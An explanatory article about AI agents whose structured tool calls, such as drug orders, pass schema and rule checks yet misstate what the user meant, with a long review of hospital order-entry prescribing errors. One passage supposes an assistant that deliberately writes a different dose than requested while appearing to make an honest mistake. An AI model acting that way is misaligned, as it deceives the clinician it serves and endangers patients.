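# When an AI Turns a Request into a Valid but Wrong Action

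## What is a valid but wrong action, and why do checks miss it?

Many AI systems now act for people as well as answer them. A language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) turns a request in ordinary language into a structured object that other software can execute, such as a drug order, a database query or a booking. When the object runs another program, programmers call it a tool call, and they call a system that issues tool calls on someone's behalf an agent. Before the object runs, software usually tests it against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values an output may have. It may then test the object against rules of the field, such as spending limits or maximum doses. A constraint check is any automatic test of an action against fixed rules, from format to dosing limits.

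A valid but wrong action is a structured output that passes every check applied to it but does not express what the person meant. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026), which tests restaurant-ordering agents, describes language models in this role as "transaction compilers" that translate an intention into an object that may charge money or set off a safety-relevant process. (JSON is the text format used for most such objects.) *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a wider version of this problem in software engineering, the "intent gap" between what a user means and what a program does, and notes that it was a problem long before AI wrote any code.

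In a hypothetical case, a doctor tells a hospital's AI assistant to start a patient on 50 micrograms of levothyroxine once a day. Levothyroxine replaces the hormone that an underactive thyroid fails to supply. The assistant writes an order with the right patient, drug and frequency, but enters the strength as 100 micrograms. The tablet label published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, lists twelve strengths from 25 to 300 micrograms, including 50 and 100. A dose of 100 micrograms is not high either. NDCList's *Primary Hypothyroidism in Adults and in Adolescents*, a copy of the prescribing text, gives the average full replacement dose as about 1.6 micrograms per kilogram a day, which is 100 to 125 micrograms for a 70-kilogram adult. The wrong order therefore looks more ordinary than the right one. The doctor may have had good reason to start low, since age and heart health both affect the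 starting dose, but the order has no field for recording that reason.

### What each layer of checking guarantees

The order might be `{"patient_id": "4417", "drug": "levothyroxine", "strength_mcg": 100, "frequency": "once daily"}`. It passes a syntax check, which tests whether a program can read it, because the braces match and the quotation marks close. The same check would stop an order that broke off halfway.

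Next, the schema check confirms that the order has the required fields, that the strength is a number, and that any field with a fixed list of options holds one of them. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system whose passenger field must hold an integer. It says that the model might write "two" without enforcement, but that with enforcement the response always contains the number 2. That claim is too strong, because a schema that requires an integer also accepts 3, and only the traveler can tell which number is right.

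A schema catches more errors when its author includes more constraints, but most authors include few. In *SilentProbe*, Li and Guo (2026) audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 published descriptions of web services. Only 7.5% of the parameters listed their permitted values, and 15.2% carried any constraint that a machine could check. In 40.1% of the documents, the prose stated at least one rule that the schema left out. Li and Guo also sent deliberately faulty requests to live commercial services. The services returned an explicit error for all 111 requests that broke a machine-checkable constraint, but 44 of the 61 requests that broke a prose-only constraint failed silently.

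The tools limit what an author can add to a schema, though. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists minimum and maximum values as unsupported, whereas OpenAI's *Structured outputs* and Google's *Structured outputs* list them as supported. A hospital that wants a dose ceiling may therefore have to write it into separate code. A ceiling would not stop the levothyroxine order, because 100 micrograms is well below any sensible limit.

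A third layer looks up the names in a call to check that patient 4417 exists, that the pharmacy stocks the drug, and that the tool is on the model's list of available tools. Models do invent such names. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, gave ten models prompts meant to provoke bad calls. When the models wrote raw JSON unconstrained by the tool list, 34 calls named a tool that did not exist. When the interface enforced a schema, the number fell to 3, all from two of the weakest models. A lookup stops every call of this kind, but it confirms only that each name refers to something. If the model enters patient 4418 instead of 4417, and both exist, the call still passes.

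The last checks are domain rules, which cover dose limits, allergies, drug interactions and stock. Li recommends that software validate every order against the business catalog and the safety policy, and that it stop and ask for clarification when validation fails instead of repairing safety-critical fields by itself. These rules prevent real harm, but they guarantee only that an order breaks none of the rules somebody thought to write. A rule based on the prescribing text's advice to change the dose in steps of 12.5 to 25 micrograms would flag a jump from 50 to 100, but it would not catch the 100 micrograms here because this patient is new to the drug and has no earlier dose. The same text recommends the full replacement dose from the start for an otherwise healthy adult who is not elderly and has had the condition only briefly.

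The order goes through. It is valid relative to these four layers, and the definition should say so, because whether an action is valid depends on which checks are applied to it. Adding a rule would cause some valid but wrong actions to be rejected.

### How constrained decoding guarantees form

Developers can prevent badly formatted output instead of discarding it afterward. A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Before a token is chosen, constrained decoding identifies which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes a system that converts the schema into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are allowed. The system checks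 the grammar again after every token, because an opening brace that is valid at the start of an object is invalid halfway through a field name. On OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, its model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the constraint added.

The general definition is short. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraints of this sort, writes Φ for a test that accepts some set of strings and ω for the text so far. The text is completable if some continuation ω′ would make the whole pass:

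$$\text{completable}(\omega,\Phi)\;=\;\exists\,\omega'\in\Sigma^{*}.\;\Phi(\omega\omega')$$

Here Σ* is the set of all strings. At every step, the decoder keeps the text completable. *ChopChop* calls the procedure sound if every string it produces satisfies Φ, and complete if every string that satisfies Φ has a nonzero probability of being produced. Vendors advertise soundness, but completeness deserves as much attention, because a complete decoder can produce every legal order, including the one for 100 micrograms.

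Suppose, with invented figures, that for the strength field the model gives probability 0.5 to `100`, 0.3 to `50` and 0.2 to the word "fifty", which is the correct dose in the wrong format. The schema requires a number, so the mask removes "fifty" and the decoder rescales the other two probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, without using what the doctor said. If the model had been allowed to output "fifty", a format check would have caught it and the model would have tried again. Instead, part of that probability moves to `100`, a wrong dose that no format check will stop.

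Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, measured form and content separately for five small models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that matched the schema from between 78.6% and 100%, depending on the model, to 100% for all five. Content also improved, as two models that had been writing prices as text, such as "$4.98", now wrote correct plain numbers. Other errors remained. One task required a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model called only the search, with or without the constraint. The schema allowed this because it accepted any list of at least one call. A schema that required two calls would have blocked the mistake, but whoever wrote it would have had to know in advance that this request needed two. Under the constraint, another model produced both calls, but the body of its email read "1.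 2. 3. 4. 5."

These models are tiny by current standards, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the suite has only 14 tasks, so the figures do not apply to the systems companies now deploy. The division of labor still applies to those systems because it follows from the method. Larger models fail less often, for separate reasons, but even the strongest model in Li's ordering test got about one order in five wrong, though its output matched the schema every time.

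There is some evidence that constraining output to a schema can also hurt. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema competes with reasoning in models below about 3 billion parameters, which need room to write down intermediate steps. It calls the worrying result "wrong answer, valid schema". *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) cites a finding by Lee that the apparent gains from constrained decoding in one tool-calling task came largely from repairing unreadable outputs, so what was reported as better judgment was largely better form.

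Vendors acknowledge that output can match the schema and still be wrong. OpenAI warned at the launch in 2024 that the model might still make mistakes in the values. Google tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". OpenAI's current guide adds that if the user's text has nothing to do with the schema, the model will still try to fill in the fields and may invent values.

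### Failures of a different kind

Malformed output is the reverse of a valid but wrong action, because its meaning can be right even though its form is wrong. *Better Models* (Ronacher, 2026) describes an example in Pi, a coding tool in which a language model edits files through structured calls. Two recent Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, kept adding invented fields such as `requireUnique` to their edits, which older Claude models did not do. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the edit itself was correct to the byte. About 20% of the calls in one user's session failed this way, and strict schema enforcement removed the problem. After each rejection, Pi asked the model to try again, which took some extra time. A valid but wrong action triggers no such retry, because no check has detected an error.

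A system can also correctly translate a request that was itself a bad idea. If the doctor asks for 300 micrograms for a frail patient with heart disease and the assistant writes 300, the order is dangerous even though it matches the request. Domain rules are designed for such cases, and they work because the danger is visible in the order and the patient's record.

One of Li's test cases is near the border between a request that is a bad idea and a valid but wrong action. A customer says, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." The correct response is to reject the order, even though the customer asked for cheese sauce. Whether a rule can do so depends on how the model translates the request. If the model copies "no dairy" into the order's field for dietary constraints, a program can compare that field with the ingredients of cheese sauce. If the model drops the phrase, the result is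 an ordinary order for fries with cheese sauce, which is valid but wrong.

A system may also understand an instruction and decline to follow it. Open refusals are easy to recognize because OpenAI returns them in a separate field, and Anthropic gives them their own stop reason and lets the refusal message override the schema. Quiet disobedience is harder to detect. If an assistant read 50 correctly and wrote 100 on purpose, the order would be identical to one produced by an honest mistake, and it would technically meet the definition of valid but wrong. The term is better kept for translation errors, because the two problems need different remedies. A clearer request or a better model may prevent a misreading, but neither addresses a system that is pursuing something else.

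The definition also applies only if the person meant something definite. In Lahiri's example, a user asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One program keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that occurred twice and returns 1, 3, 4. Both programs run and fit the words of the request. The first is valid but wrong if the user wanted the second, but if the user had not yet thought about the difference, it is still unclear which program is right.

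### Why a check needs evidence of what was meant

More or stricter rules would not have caught the levothyroxine order. The argument for this has five steps.

1. A constraint check is a function of the action. Call the action *a* and the verdict *C*(*a*), which is either "accept" or "reject". The fixed rules are part of *C*.
2. Consider two occasions. On one, the doctor wants 50 micrograms; on the other, a doctor with the same patient wants 100. On both, the assistant writes the same order *a*, for 100.
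3. A function returns the same output for the same input. So *C*(*a*) is the same on both occasions.
4. If the verdict is "accept", the check misses the error on the first occasion. If it is "reject", the check blocks a correct order on the second.
5. A check that is right both times must therefore take a second input, some evidence *e* that differs between the two occasions. It has to compute *C*(*a*, *e*).

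Iyer proves a version of this for tool calls in which a model names one tool but supplies the arguments of another. If those arguments happen to fit the named tool's declared format, no schema checker can reject the call. It differs from a genuine call to that tool only in intent, "which is not a function of R or σ alone", where R is the list of tools and σ their declared formats. Iyer concedes that the propositions follow directly from the definitions, which also means that a better schema would not remove the problem.

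A check that knows which orders are usual could do better than chance without seeing the request, because a rare order may be more likely to be a slip than a common one. But it still couldn't tell intended orders from slips when the orders are identical. Suppose that out of 1,000 orders for 100 micrograms, 990 are intended and 10 are slips (again, invented figures). The check can either accept them all and miss 10 errors, or reject them all and obstruct 990 doctors. In the case at hand, the usual pattern would also mislead the check, because 100 micrograms is near the textbook dose and 50 is the one that would stand out.

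Besides the request itself, anything that varies with what the person meant can serve as evidence to some degree, such as a recorded diagnosis (clinicians call this the indication for a drug). But the evidence has to come from somewhere other than the action. If a second program reads the order and produces the sentence "levothyroxine, 100 micrograms, once a day", the sentence will match the order even when the order is wrong, so the software can't use it to detect a mistake. It becomes useful when the doctor reads it, because the doctor knows what was meant. Shared sources cause a subtler version of the same failure. If a speech recognizer has already turned "fifty" into "one hundred", a checker that compares the order with the transcript will approve it. Iyer acknowledges a similar limitation, in that the resolver that screens the calls and the classifier that counts the errors read the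 same list of tools, so both would miss a mistake in the list.

An experiment on agents shows how much the second input matters. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted the first tool call in a task and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still fitted the schema: Manchester instead of London, a related drug, or another patient's number. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could work out the right calls and answers from each request. When Gurram scored the runs against these, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% in unaltered runs to 74.5% in altered ones, over 1,085 pairs of runs and seven models. Gurram then had three language models judge the same runs by majority vote, comparing each answer with a reference text that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving its solution. They found a rise of 2.5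 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The injected errors were the same in both analyses, but the judges had no information that would let them tell a right temperature from a wrong one.

The models in that experiment are mostly from 2024 and 2025, and the high error rate in the untouched runs is partly due to the test software, which did not give the agents the tools' parameter formats. The relevant result for the argument is the contrast between the two ways of scoring. Gurram's audit also shows that evidence of intent can be wrong. In 360 of 945 tasks, the sequence of calls that the benchmark stored as correct contradicted the request the agent had seen.

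Checks that can see the user's request catch more of these errors but still miss some. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for testing tool calls, first applies schema rules and then passes the call to a helper model along with the user's task. It caught all the syntax errors, and the helper found 60 to 70% of the errors in meaning. Some of the errors in meaning involved the tool's documentation, such as entering a company's name where the description called for a stock ticker, so the figure doesn't purely measure how often a model can recover what the user meant.

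Checks on checks have to end with a person. Lahiri makes this point about specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do. Software can verify a program against its specification, but for the specification itself "there is no oracle", no independent source of the right answer, other than the user. A request in words is good evidence of what the user wants, but it isn't proof, because people misspeak.

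### Sixty possible orders

An example with invented numbers shows how little the rules can do by themselves. A clinic has 4 patients, stocks levothyroxine in 5 strengths (25, 50, 75, 100 and 300 micrograms) and allows 3 frequencies (daily, every other day, weekly). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 possible orders. The clinic's rules forbid the 300 microgram tablet for everyone, which removes 4 × 3 = 12 orders and leaves 48. The doctor meant one of these, so the other 47 are valid but wrong for this request.

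| Input to the check, besides the order | Orders it accepts | Wrong ones among them | Stops the 100 microgram order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 59 | No |
| The clinic's rules | 48 | 47 | No |
| The rules and the patient the doctor meant | 12 | 11 | No |
| The rules and the strength the doctor meant | 12 | 11 | Yes |
| The rules, the patient and the strength | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| The whole request | 1 | 0 | Yes |

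The figure of 47 in 48 counts the different mistakes the rules would let through if the system made them. It is not an error rate, because a competent system does not choose orders at random and may pick the right one nearly every time.

Tighter rules reduce the number of valid but wrong actions but don't solve the problem. If the clinic forbade 40 of the 60 orders, 19 of the remaining 20 would still be wrong for this request, and doctors who wanted one of the newly forbidden orders could no longer place it. A sensible clinic permits each of the 48 orders because each is the right answer to some request.

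We can express the same point in bits, the unit in which information theory counts yes-or-no answers. Singling out one order among 60 equally likely ones takes log₂ 60 ≈ 5.91 bits. The rules supply log₂(60/48) ≈ 0.32 bits, and the remaining 5.58 or so have to come from the doctor. But even partial evidence can catch an error if it concerns the part of the order that is wrong. A check given only the number 50, without the patient or the frequency, would have stopped the order for 100.

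### Semantic parsing and order entry

This problem appeared in two fields, semantic parsing and hospital order entry, decades before language models. Semantic parsing translates ordinary language into a formal language that a computer can execute or check. For example, a program that turns a manager's question into a database query is a semantic parser. Clinicians use hospital order entry systems to order drugs, tests and procedures. The medical literature calls this software CPOE, for computerized provider order entry.

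Semantic parsing ran into this problem because its output can run and still be wrong. OpenAI's launch example illustrates this. A user asks an assistant for every order placed in May of the previous year that was fulfilled but arrived late. The schema has columns for the dates an order was placed, shipped, delivered and expected, along with six comparison operators. The correct query compares the delivery date with the expected date, but one that compares the shipping date with the expected date also fits the schema and returns real orders, some of them the wrong ones. Researchers would have learned almost nothing about whether their parsers worked by counting the queries that ran, so they had to collect reference answers to compare against. Constrained decoding later proved useful in the field, especially where training examples were scarce, as *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*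 notes, but researchers still needed reference answers.

Hospitals encountered this problem with order entry systems, which replace handwriting with menus and required fields. These systems remove invalid options for a clinician, roughly as constrained decoding does for a model. A strength menu that lists only marketed tablets prevents illegible doses and strengths that no one makes, but a clinician who wants 50 can still click the wrong line and order 100.

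## How do clinicians end up placing orders they did not mean?

A doctor who wants 50 micrograms of levothyroxine can end up ordering 100 in several ways. The doctor may click the wrong line of a menu or mistype the number in a hurry. The form may open with 100 already in the strength field, or the hospital's prewritten order may contain the wrong strength. The finished order can look the same in every case.

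Hospitals usually make fewer prescribing errors with order entry systems than on paper. *The impact of health information technology on prescribing errors in hospitals* (Devin, Cleary and Cullinan, 2020) reviewed 35 studies that compared the two. In the median study, the odds of an error were about a quarter as high on the computer as on paper (odds ratio 0.24). But 31 of the 35 studies also found errors caused by the technology, and these can cancel the gain. In *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (2012), clinical errors, such as a wrong drug or dose, rose from 1.02 to 1.39 per admission on wards that switched to electronic prescribing. Without the errors caused by the new systems, the rate would have fallen to 0.83.

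### How an error shows and how it arose

*Understanding prescribing errors for system optimisation* (Raban, Merchant and colleagues, 2024) separates an error's manifestation from its mechanism, which earlier classifications combined. The manifestation is the error as it appears in the chart, such as a wrong dose. The mechanism is what happened between the clinician and the software, such as a click on the wrong menu line. In the paper's example, a prescriber orders the wrong strength of fentanyl patch, which releases a strong opioid through the skin. The prescriber may have picked the wrong strength from a drop-down menu or left the form's default strength unchanged.

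The remedy depends on how the error happens. If prescribers are picking the wrong line, the hospital can rearrange or shorten the menu. Some evidence supports shortening it. *The safety of electronic prescribing* (2013) audited 629 admissions at two Sydney hospitals with different systems, and according to Raban and colleagues, designs with fewer menu options had a lower rate of wrong selections. But a shorter menu would not help a prescriber who never opened it. To prevent that error, the hospital would have to change the preset strength or leave the field blank so that the prescriber has to choose.

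Much of what hospitals know about these errors comes from incident reports, which describe what went wrong better than why it happened. In *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports* (2017), reviewers could assign a cause in only 403 cases, or 31%.

### Six mechanisms

Raban and colleagues built their Technology-Related Error Mechanism classification from prescribing errors at two adult hospitals and one children's hospital. They count an error as technology-related if the system's design or functions very probably contributed to it and it would be unlikely or impossible with paper prescribing. The lack of a warning does not by itself make an error technology-related. The classification has six categories of mechanism. Some of the cases below come from other studies, so their categories are inferred.

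System misconfiguration covers faults that are in the software before a clinician opens it. Hospitals store prewritten orders for common prescriptions, called order sentences, and a wrong dose in one can reach every patient whose doctor selects that sentence. The category also includes limits on what the system can do. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005), a study of a US teaching hospital, describes a patient who needed a drug to prevent organ rejection. The drug was not on the hospital's approved list, so doctors had to enter it in a separate part of the screen. The drug did not appear among the patient's medications, the order did not reach the pharmacy, and staff overlooked it for six days.

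A clinician can also write the right order in the wrong patient's record. For *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at a hospital in the English West Midlands. One senior doctor described how this happens. A doctor has one patient's record open when a nurse reports that another patient's heart rate is 200. The doctor orders a beta-blocker to slow the heart, but enters the order in the record that is already open. At the hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, patients' names did not appear on every screen, and 55% of the trainee doctors reported difficulty telling which patient they were ordering for. Researchers have found ways to count wrong-patient orders, but a reviewer often can't tell from the chart whether the prescriber picked the wrong name or used a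 record that someone else had left open.

Clinicians make selection errors when they choose the wrong option from those the system presents. Alshahrani and colleagues interviewed 23 prescribers, and 18 named wrong choices from drop-down lists as a cause of error. The drug on the next line of a list may treat a different condition. The system also suggested drug names after the first few letters, and prescribers thought imprecise touch screens made a wrong tap more likely. A junior doctor contrasted this with handwriting, where "you know what you're writing". Alshahrani and colleagues also cite an earlier case in which a wrong menu choice led to a prescription for diamorphine, a strong opioid, at 70 times the required dose.

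Clinicians can make construction errors when they build an order by typing. Raban and colleagues found cases in which the prescriber had entered a child's weight incorrectly. If a doctor types 21 kilograms for a child who weighs 12, a dose calculated per kilogram comes out 75% too high, and 21 kilograms is a normal weight for an older child. *From physician intent to the pharmacy label* (Cochran, Klepser and Morien, 2014) compared physicians' notes with the electronic prescriptions that followed and found a small but significant rate of discrepancies, often where the prescriber had entered instructions as free text.

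Editing errors start from an order with fields already filled in. Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, give the example of a prescriber who chose a prewritten order for intravenous ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug. The prescriber changed the route to oral but left in the comment "infuse over 15 minutes". A nurse or pharmacist may notice this error because the comment contradicts the route.

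A default that nobody changes may give no such clue. Alshahrani and colleagues interviewed a doctor whose patient took a 10-milligram tablet of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, once a day. The patient had trouble swallowing, so staff switched the order to a liquid, and the software reset the dose to 5 milligrams three times a day. The daily dose on the order rose from 10 to 15 milligrams, although nobody had decided to raise it.

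Workflow errors come from steps that paper ordering did not have. A doctor preparing discharge prescriptions may create orders for the hospital stay instead. Another may prescribe from a screen that has not refreshed and miss a recent change. At the hospital in Koppel's study, ordering a new dose did not cancel the old one, so a doctor who moved a drug from every eight hours to every six could enter the new order as intended and still leave the old one running.

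The classification also includes one contributing factor, the use of more than one ordering system. For example, some hospitals keep complex insulin orders on paper, so a doctor who looks only at the computer may order a drug that is already on the paper chart.

### Reconstructing what the prescriber did

Raban and colleagues extended the classification by reviewing 1,696 prescribing errors that research pharmacists had found in charts at a Sydney children's hospital in 2016 and 2017. Two clinical pharmacists independently judged whether each error was technology-related and, if so, how it arose.

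They first checked the live record to see how the prescriber had built the order, which weight had gone into the dose calculator, and whether the prescriber had documented an intention. They then simulated the error in a test copy of the system to see which options were close to the chosen one and what the form filled in if the prescriber simply pressed Enter.

The reviewers classed 526 of the errors, or 31%, as technology-related. Of these, 127 (24.1%) had more than one mechanism. For example, a prescriber might pick the wrong menu option and then edit it wrongly in the dose calculator. A better menu alone might not prevent that error.

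To measure how consistently the two reviewers applied the classification, Raban and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the reviewers agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.79 for whether an error was technology-related, based on 231 errors. If the reviewers would have agreed on 60% of them by chance (an invented figure), they actually agreed on about 92%. Kappa was 0.80 for the mechanism, but this was based on only 63 errors, all of which both reviewers had already called technology-related, so the doubtful cases were excluded. Both reviewers had also helped develop the classification, and people new to it might agree less.

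One of the reviewers' disagreements was about a dose that was wrong because the child's weight was wrong. One reviewer took it for a construction error, but the record showed that the prescriber had accurately copied an outdated weight from the emergency department's notes, so the error did not count as technology-related.

The method can explain only errors that an auditor has noticed. If a doctor wanted 50 micrograms, ordered 100 and left no note, an auditor who thought 100 reasonable would probably not flag the order, and the reviewers would never see it.

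### Which mechanisms persist

Inexperience with the software does not seem to explain most of these errors, because they persisted for years after its introduction. The longitudinal study by Raban and colleagues followed the same Sydney hospital for four years after the switch from paper, counting only errors that could have caused at least moderate harm. Technology-related errors fell from 1.49 per 100 orders in the first weeks to 0.87 after one year, but after four years the rate was 1.11, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. There may still have been a real improvement, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 41% reduction to an 8% increase. But at four years, 21 of the 26 errors with the potential for major harm were technology-related.

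Workflow was the most frequent mechanism in all three periods, whereas the English prescribers talked about menus. The two hospitals use different systems, so their errors may differ. People may also remember a wrong click more easily than a step they never knew they had missed. *High-risk medicines and technology-related prescribing errors in 2 pediatric hospitals* (2026) also found that workflow was the most frequent mechanism. In that study, 47.4% of the technology-related errors were duplicate orders and 20.9% were wrong doses. Checking one order at a time can miss a duplicate, because each order may be fine by itself.

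### When the screen changes the intention

In the mechanisms so far, the clinician starts with the right intention, but Koppel and colleagues found that the display could also mislead doctors about what to order. The hospital's screens listed doses according to what the pharmacy bought and stored. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10 milligram units, the screen showed 10, and some trainee doctors took that for the usual or minimum effective dose. In a survey of 261 trainees, 73% said they had used the display in the previous three months to find a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed, and 82% said they had used it to find the range of doses.

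A doctor misled in this way means to order 10 milligrams and also means to order the usual dose, believing they are the same. The order matches the first description of the intention but not the second, so whether it is valid but wrong depends on which description we use. Comparing the order with the doctor's stated request would not reveal the mistake, because it happened before the request.

Koppel and colleagues identified 22 kinds of error risk through interviews, focus groups, observation and the survey. They attributed ten to information scattered across systems that did not communicate, and twelve to software rules that fitted badly with how the hospital worked. The survey recorded what doctors reported and did not count errors or harm. All the data came from one hospital with an old, mostly monochrome system. AHRQ, the US health research agency that funded the study, cautioned that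 findings about one hospital and one product might not apply to the whole industry.

### How many known errors the software accepts

Schiff, Amato and colleagues tested 13 order entry systems at 16 sites for *Computerised physician order entry-related medication errors* (2015). They started with 10,060 error reports in which the reporter had marked order entry as a contributing cause, though only about half had enough detail to determine the system's role. They based test scenarios on the recurring errors, including wrong units, large overdoses and drugs to which the patient was allergic. Clinicians with at least a year's experience of each system were asked to enter these orders for test patients. They knew the orders were wrong but were told to go ahead as they normally would.

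The systems accepted 298 of the 375 erroneous orders and blocked 59. The other 18 could not be tested. Schiff and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 79.5%, which includes the untestable orders in the total. Without them, the rate is 83.5%. The observers also rated how hard each order was to place.

| Difficulty of placing the erroneous order | Orders | Share of the 357 testable orders |
|---|---|---|
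| Easy, with no warning and no extra steps | 100 | 28.0% |
| Minor workaround, with no warning | 101 | 28.3% |
| A warning that the user could ignore or dismiss with a click | 69 | 19.3% |
| Difficult, requiring deliberate effort | 28 | 7.8% |
| Impossible | 59 | 16.5% |

In 75% of attempts, the systems accepted an order for 60 milliliters of insulin instead of 60 units. At the common concentration of 100 units per milliliter, 60 milliliters contains 6,000 units. The systems protected best against a thousandfold overdose of levothyroxine, but even then the clinician saw no specific warning in 37.5% of attempts. One system produced no alerts because staff had turned them off for an upgrade several months earlier and never turned them back on.

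These results mostly concern weak constraint checks, since many of the systems either had no rule against the order or let users click past it. Schiff and colleagues had to choose orders that an expert could recognize as wrong, so they could not have included an order for 100 micrograms of levothyroxine in place of 50.

The study also did not test whether a pharmacist would have intercepted the orders. At the hospital in Koppel's study, pharmacists reviewed every order and rejected about 4%.

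Systems have changed since 2015, but the Sydney research suggests that the gaps did not close quickly. In 2021, five years after the launch there, pharmacists used the test system to re-enter the orders that had contained technology-related errors. The system offered some protection against 32.7% of the errors, even counting menus that no longer listed the wrong option as protection. More warnings would not necessarily help. Prescribers told Alshahrani and colleagues that they had grown complacent because they expected the system to catch mistakes, and that they dismissed its warnings without thinking because there were so many.

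### When a language model fills in the order

None of these studies involved a language model, so we can only infer how far their findings apply to one. Misconfiguration errors should carry over almost unchanged, because a wrong dose in a prewritten order will mislead a model as easily as a doctor. Construction errors should too, because a model can also write the wrong weight or free-text instruction.

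Defaults may be a bigger problem for models than for people. If a model switched baclofen from tablet to liquid through the same software, it would get the same reset dose and would have to detect the change. A model can also fill in its own defaults when a request leaves a field open, and the resulting order doesn't show which values came from the model rather than the doctor.

A model that writes structured orders would make different selection errors from a clinician. Its wrong choices are more likely to be options that resemble the right one in name or meaning, or that are more common, such as 100 micrograms instead of 50. Rearranging the menu would do little to prevent these errors, because the model cannot misclick and is not affected by the distance between options on a screen. Removing options that nobody needs could still help.

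A model that handles several patients in one conversation could carry over an earlier patient's number, an error much like the clinician's wrong-record error. It could also make some of the same workflow errors, such as calling the tool for inpatient orders when the doctor wanted a discharge prescription, relying on an outdated medication list, or adding a new dose without cancelling the old one. Habits left over from paper charts, tiredness at the end of a shift and imprecise touch screens have no direct equivalent for a model.

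A language model can also cause a kind of error that the classification does not cover. In most of the hospital cases, the person who decided what to order also entered the order. When a doctor instructs an assistant, the model has to interpret the instruction, and it can misread it even if every menu, default and patient record is correct. But the instruction can also leave better evidence of what the doctor meant. The reviewers in Sydney had to search the charts for notes on the prescriber's intention, whereas an assistant can store the doctor's own words with the order.

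## How can wrong orders be counted when nobody reports them?

A doctor who orders 100 micrograms of levothyroxine instead of 50 may notice a minute later, cancel the order and enter a new one for 50. Few doctors would report such a slip, because no patient got the wrong dose. But the hospital's software logs both orders and the cancellation, so researchers can search millions of log entries for what they call retract-and-reorder events, in which a clinician cancels an order soon after placing it, then places it again with something changed.

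Hospitals that wait for staff to report errors miss most of them. NQF's *Measure Worksheet*, a 2020 review by the US body that endorses measures of health care quality, cites a study in which voluntary reports identified only 4 of 393 harmful events. It also cites a national database of reported errors, which held an average of 9 wrong-patient orders per hospital over seven months. Montefiore Medical Center in New York searched its logs and estimated that its clinicians placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in one year.

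### From quick cancellations to named errors

Ross Koppel, whose 2005 study described how order entry systems can mislead doctors, later tested whether quick cancellations indicate errors. According to *Identifying drug orders stopped within 45 minutes of prescribing can help detect medication errors*, a summary of the work, his team examined 114 drug orders that 75 physicians at an urban hospital had stopped within two hours. The team interviewed the physicians, and a pharmacist or another physician reviewed each order. They judged 66% of the orders stopped within 45 minutes inappropriate, compared with 55% of all those stopped within two hours. *Analysis of quickly stopped Rx orders provides new tool* (Medical Xpress, 2008) quotes Koppel as saying that the team left out orders stopped in the first minute to avoid counting typing mistakes.

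A cancellation suggests that something was wrong with an order without showing what it was. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, looked at the clinician's next order as well. The version of their method that NQF reviewed finds wrong-patient orders in four steps:

1. Collect every order and every cancellation in the period.
2. Keep the orders that a clinician cancelled within 10 minutes of placing them.
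3. For each one, find the next order that the same clinician placed for a different patient within 10 minutes of the cancellation, and did not cancel.
4. If the two orders are for the same thing, count one event.

In symbols, let order *i* have a clinician *c*, a patient *p*, content *o*, a time of placing *t* and a time of cancellation *r*, in minutes. Orders *i* and *j* form an event if

$$r_i-t_i\le 10,\qquad 0\le t_j-r_i\le 10,\qquad c_i=c_j,\qquad p_i\ne p_j,\qquad o_i\approx o_j$$

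The last condition requires only the same general order, because the software may adjust a dose to the second patient's weight.

Here is an invented log from one morning.

| Time | Clinician | Patient | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Adams | 4417 | Orders a chest X-ray |
| 09:01 | Adams | 4417 | Cancels the chest X-ray |
| 09:03 | Adams | 4418 | Orders a chest X-ray |
| 09:10 | Adams | 4417 | Orders levothyroxine, 100 micrograms |
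| 09:24 | Adams | 4417 | Cancels the levothyroxine |
| 09:25 | Adams | 4417 | Orders levothyroxine, 50 micrograms |
| 09:30 | Baker | 4420 | Orders potassium |
| 09:36 | Chen | 4420 | Cancels the potassium |
| 09:37 | Chen | 4421 | Orders potassium |
| 09:50 | Baker | 4422 | Orders levothyroxine, 100 micrograms |

Adams cancelled the X-ray after one minute and ordered it for another patient two minutes later, so the query counts a wrong-patient event. It doesn't count Adams's levothyroxine orders because both were for the same patient. A separate query for wrong doses, which allows 30 minutes for the cancellation and 10 for the new order, would count them. The potassium looks like another wrong-patient order, but neither query counts it because Chen cancelled an order that Baker had placed. If Baker had meant to order 50 micrograms at 09:50 and never noticed the mistake, no query of this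 kind would find it, because the log would contain only one ordinary order.

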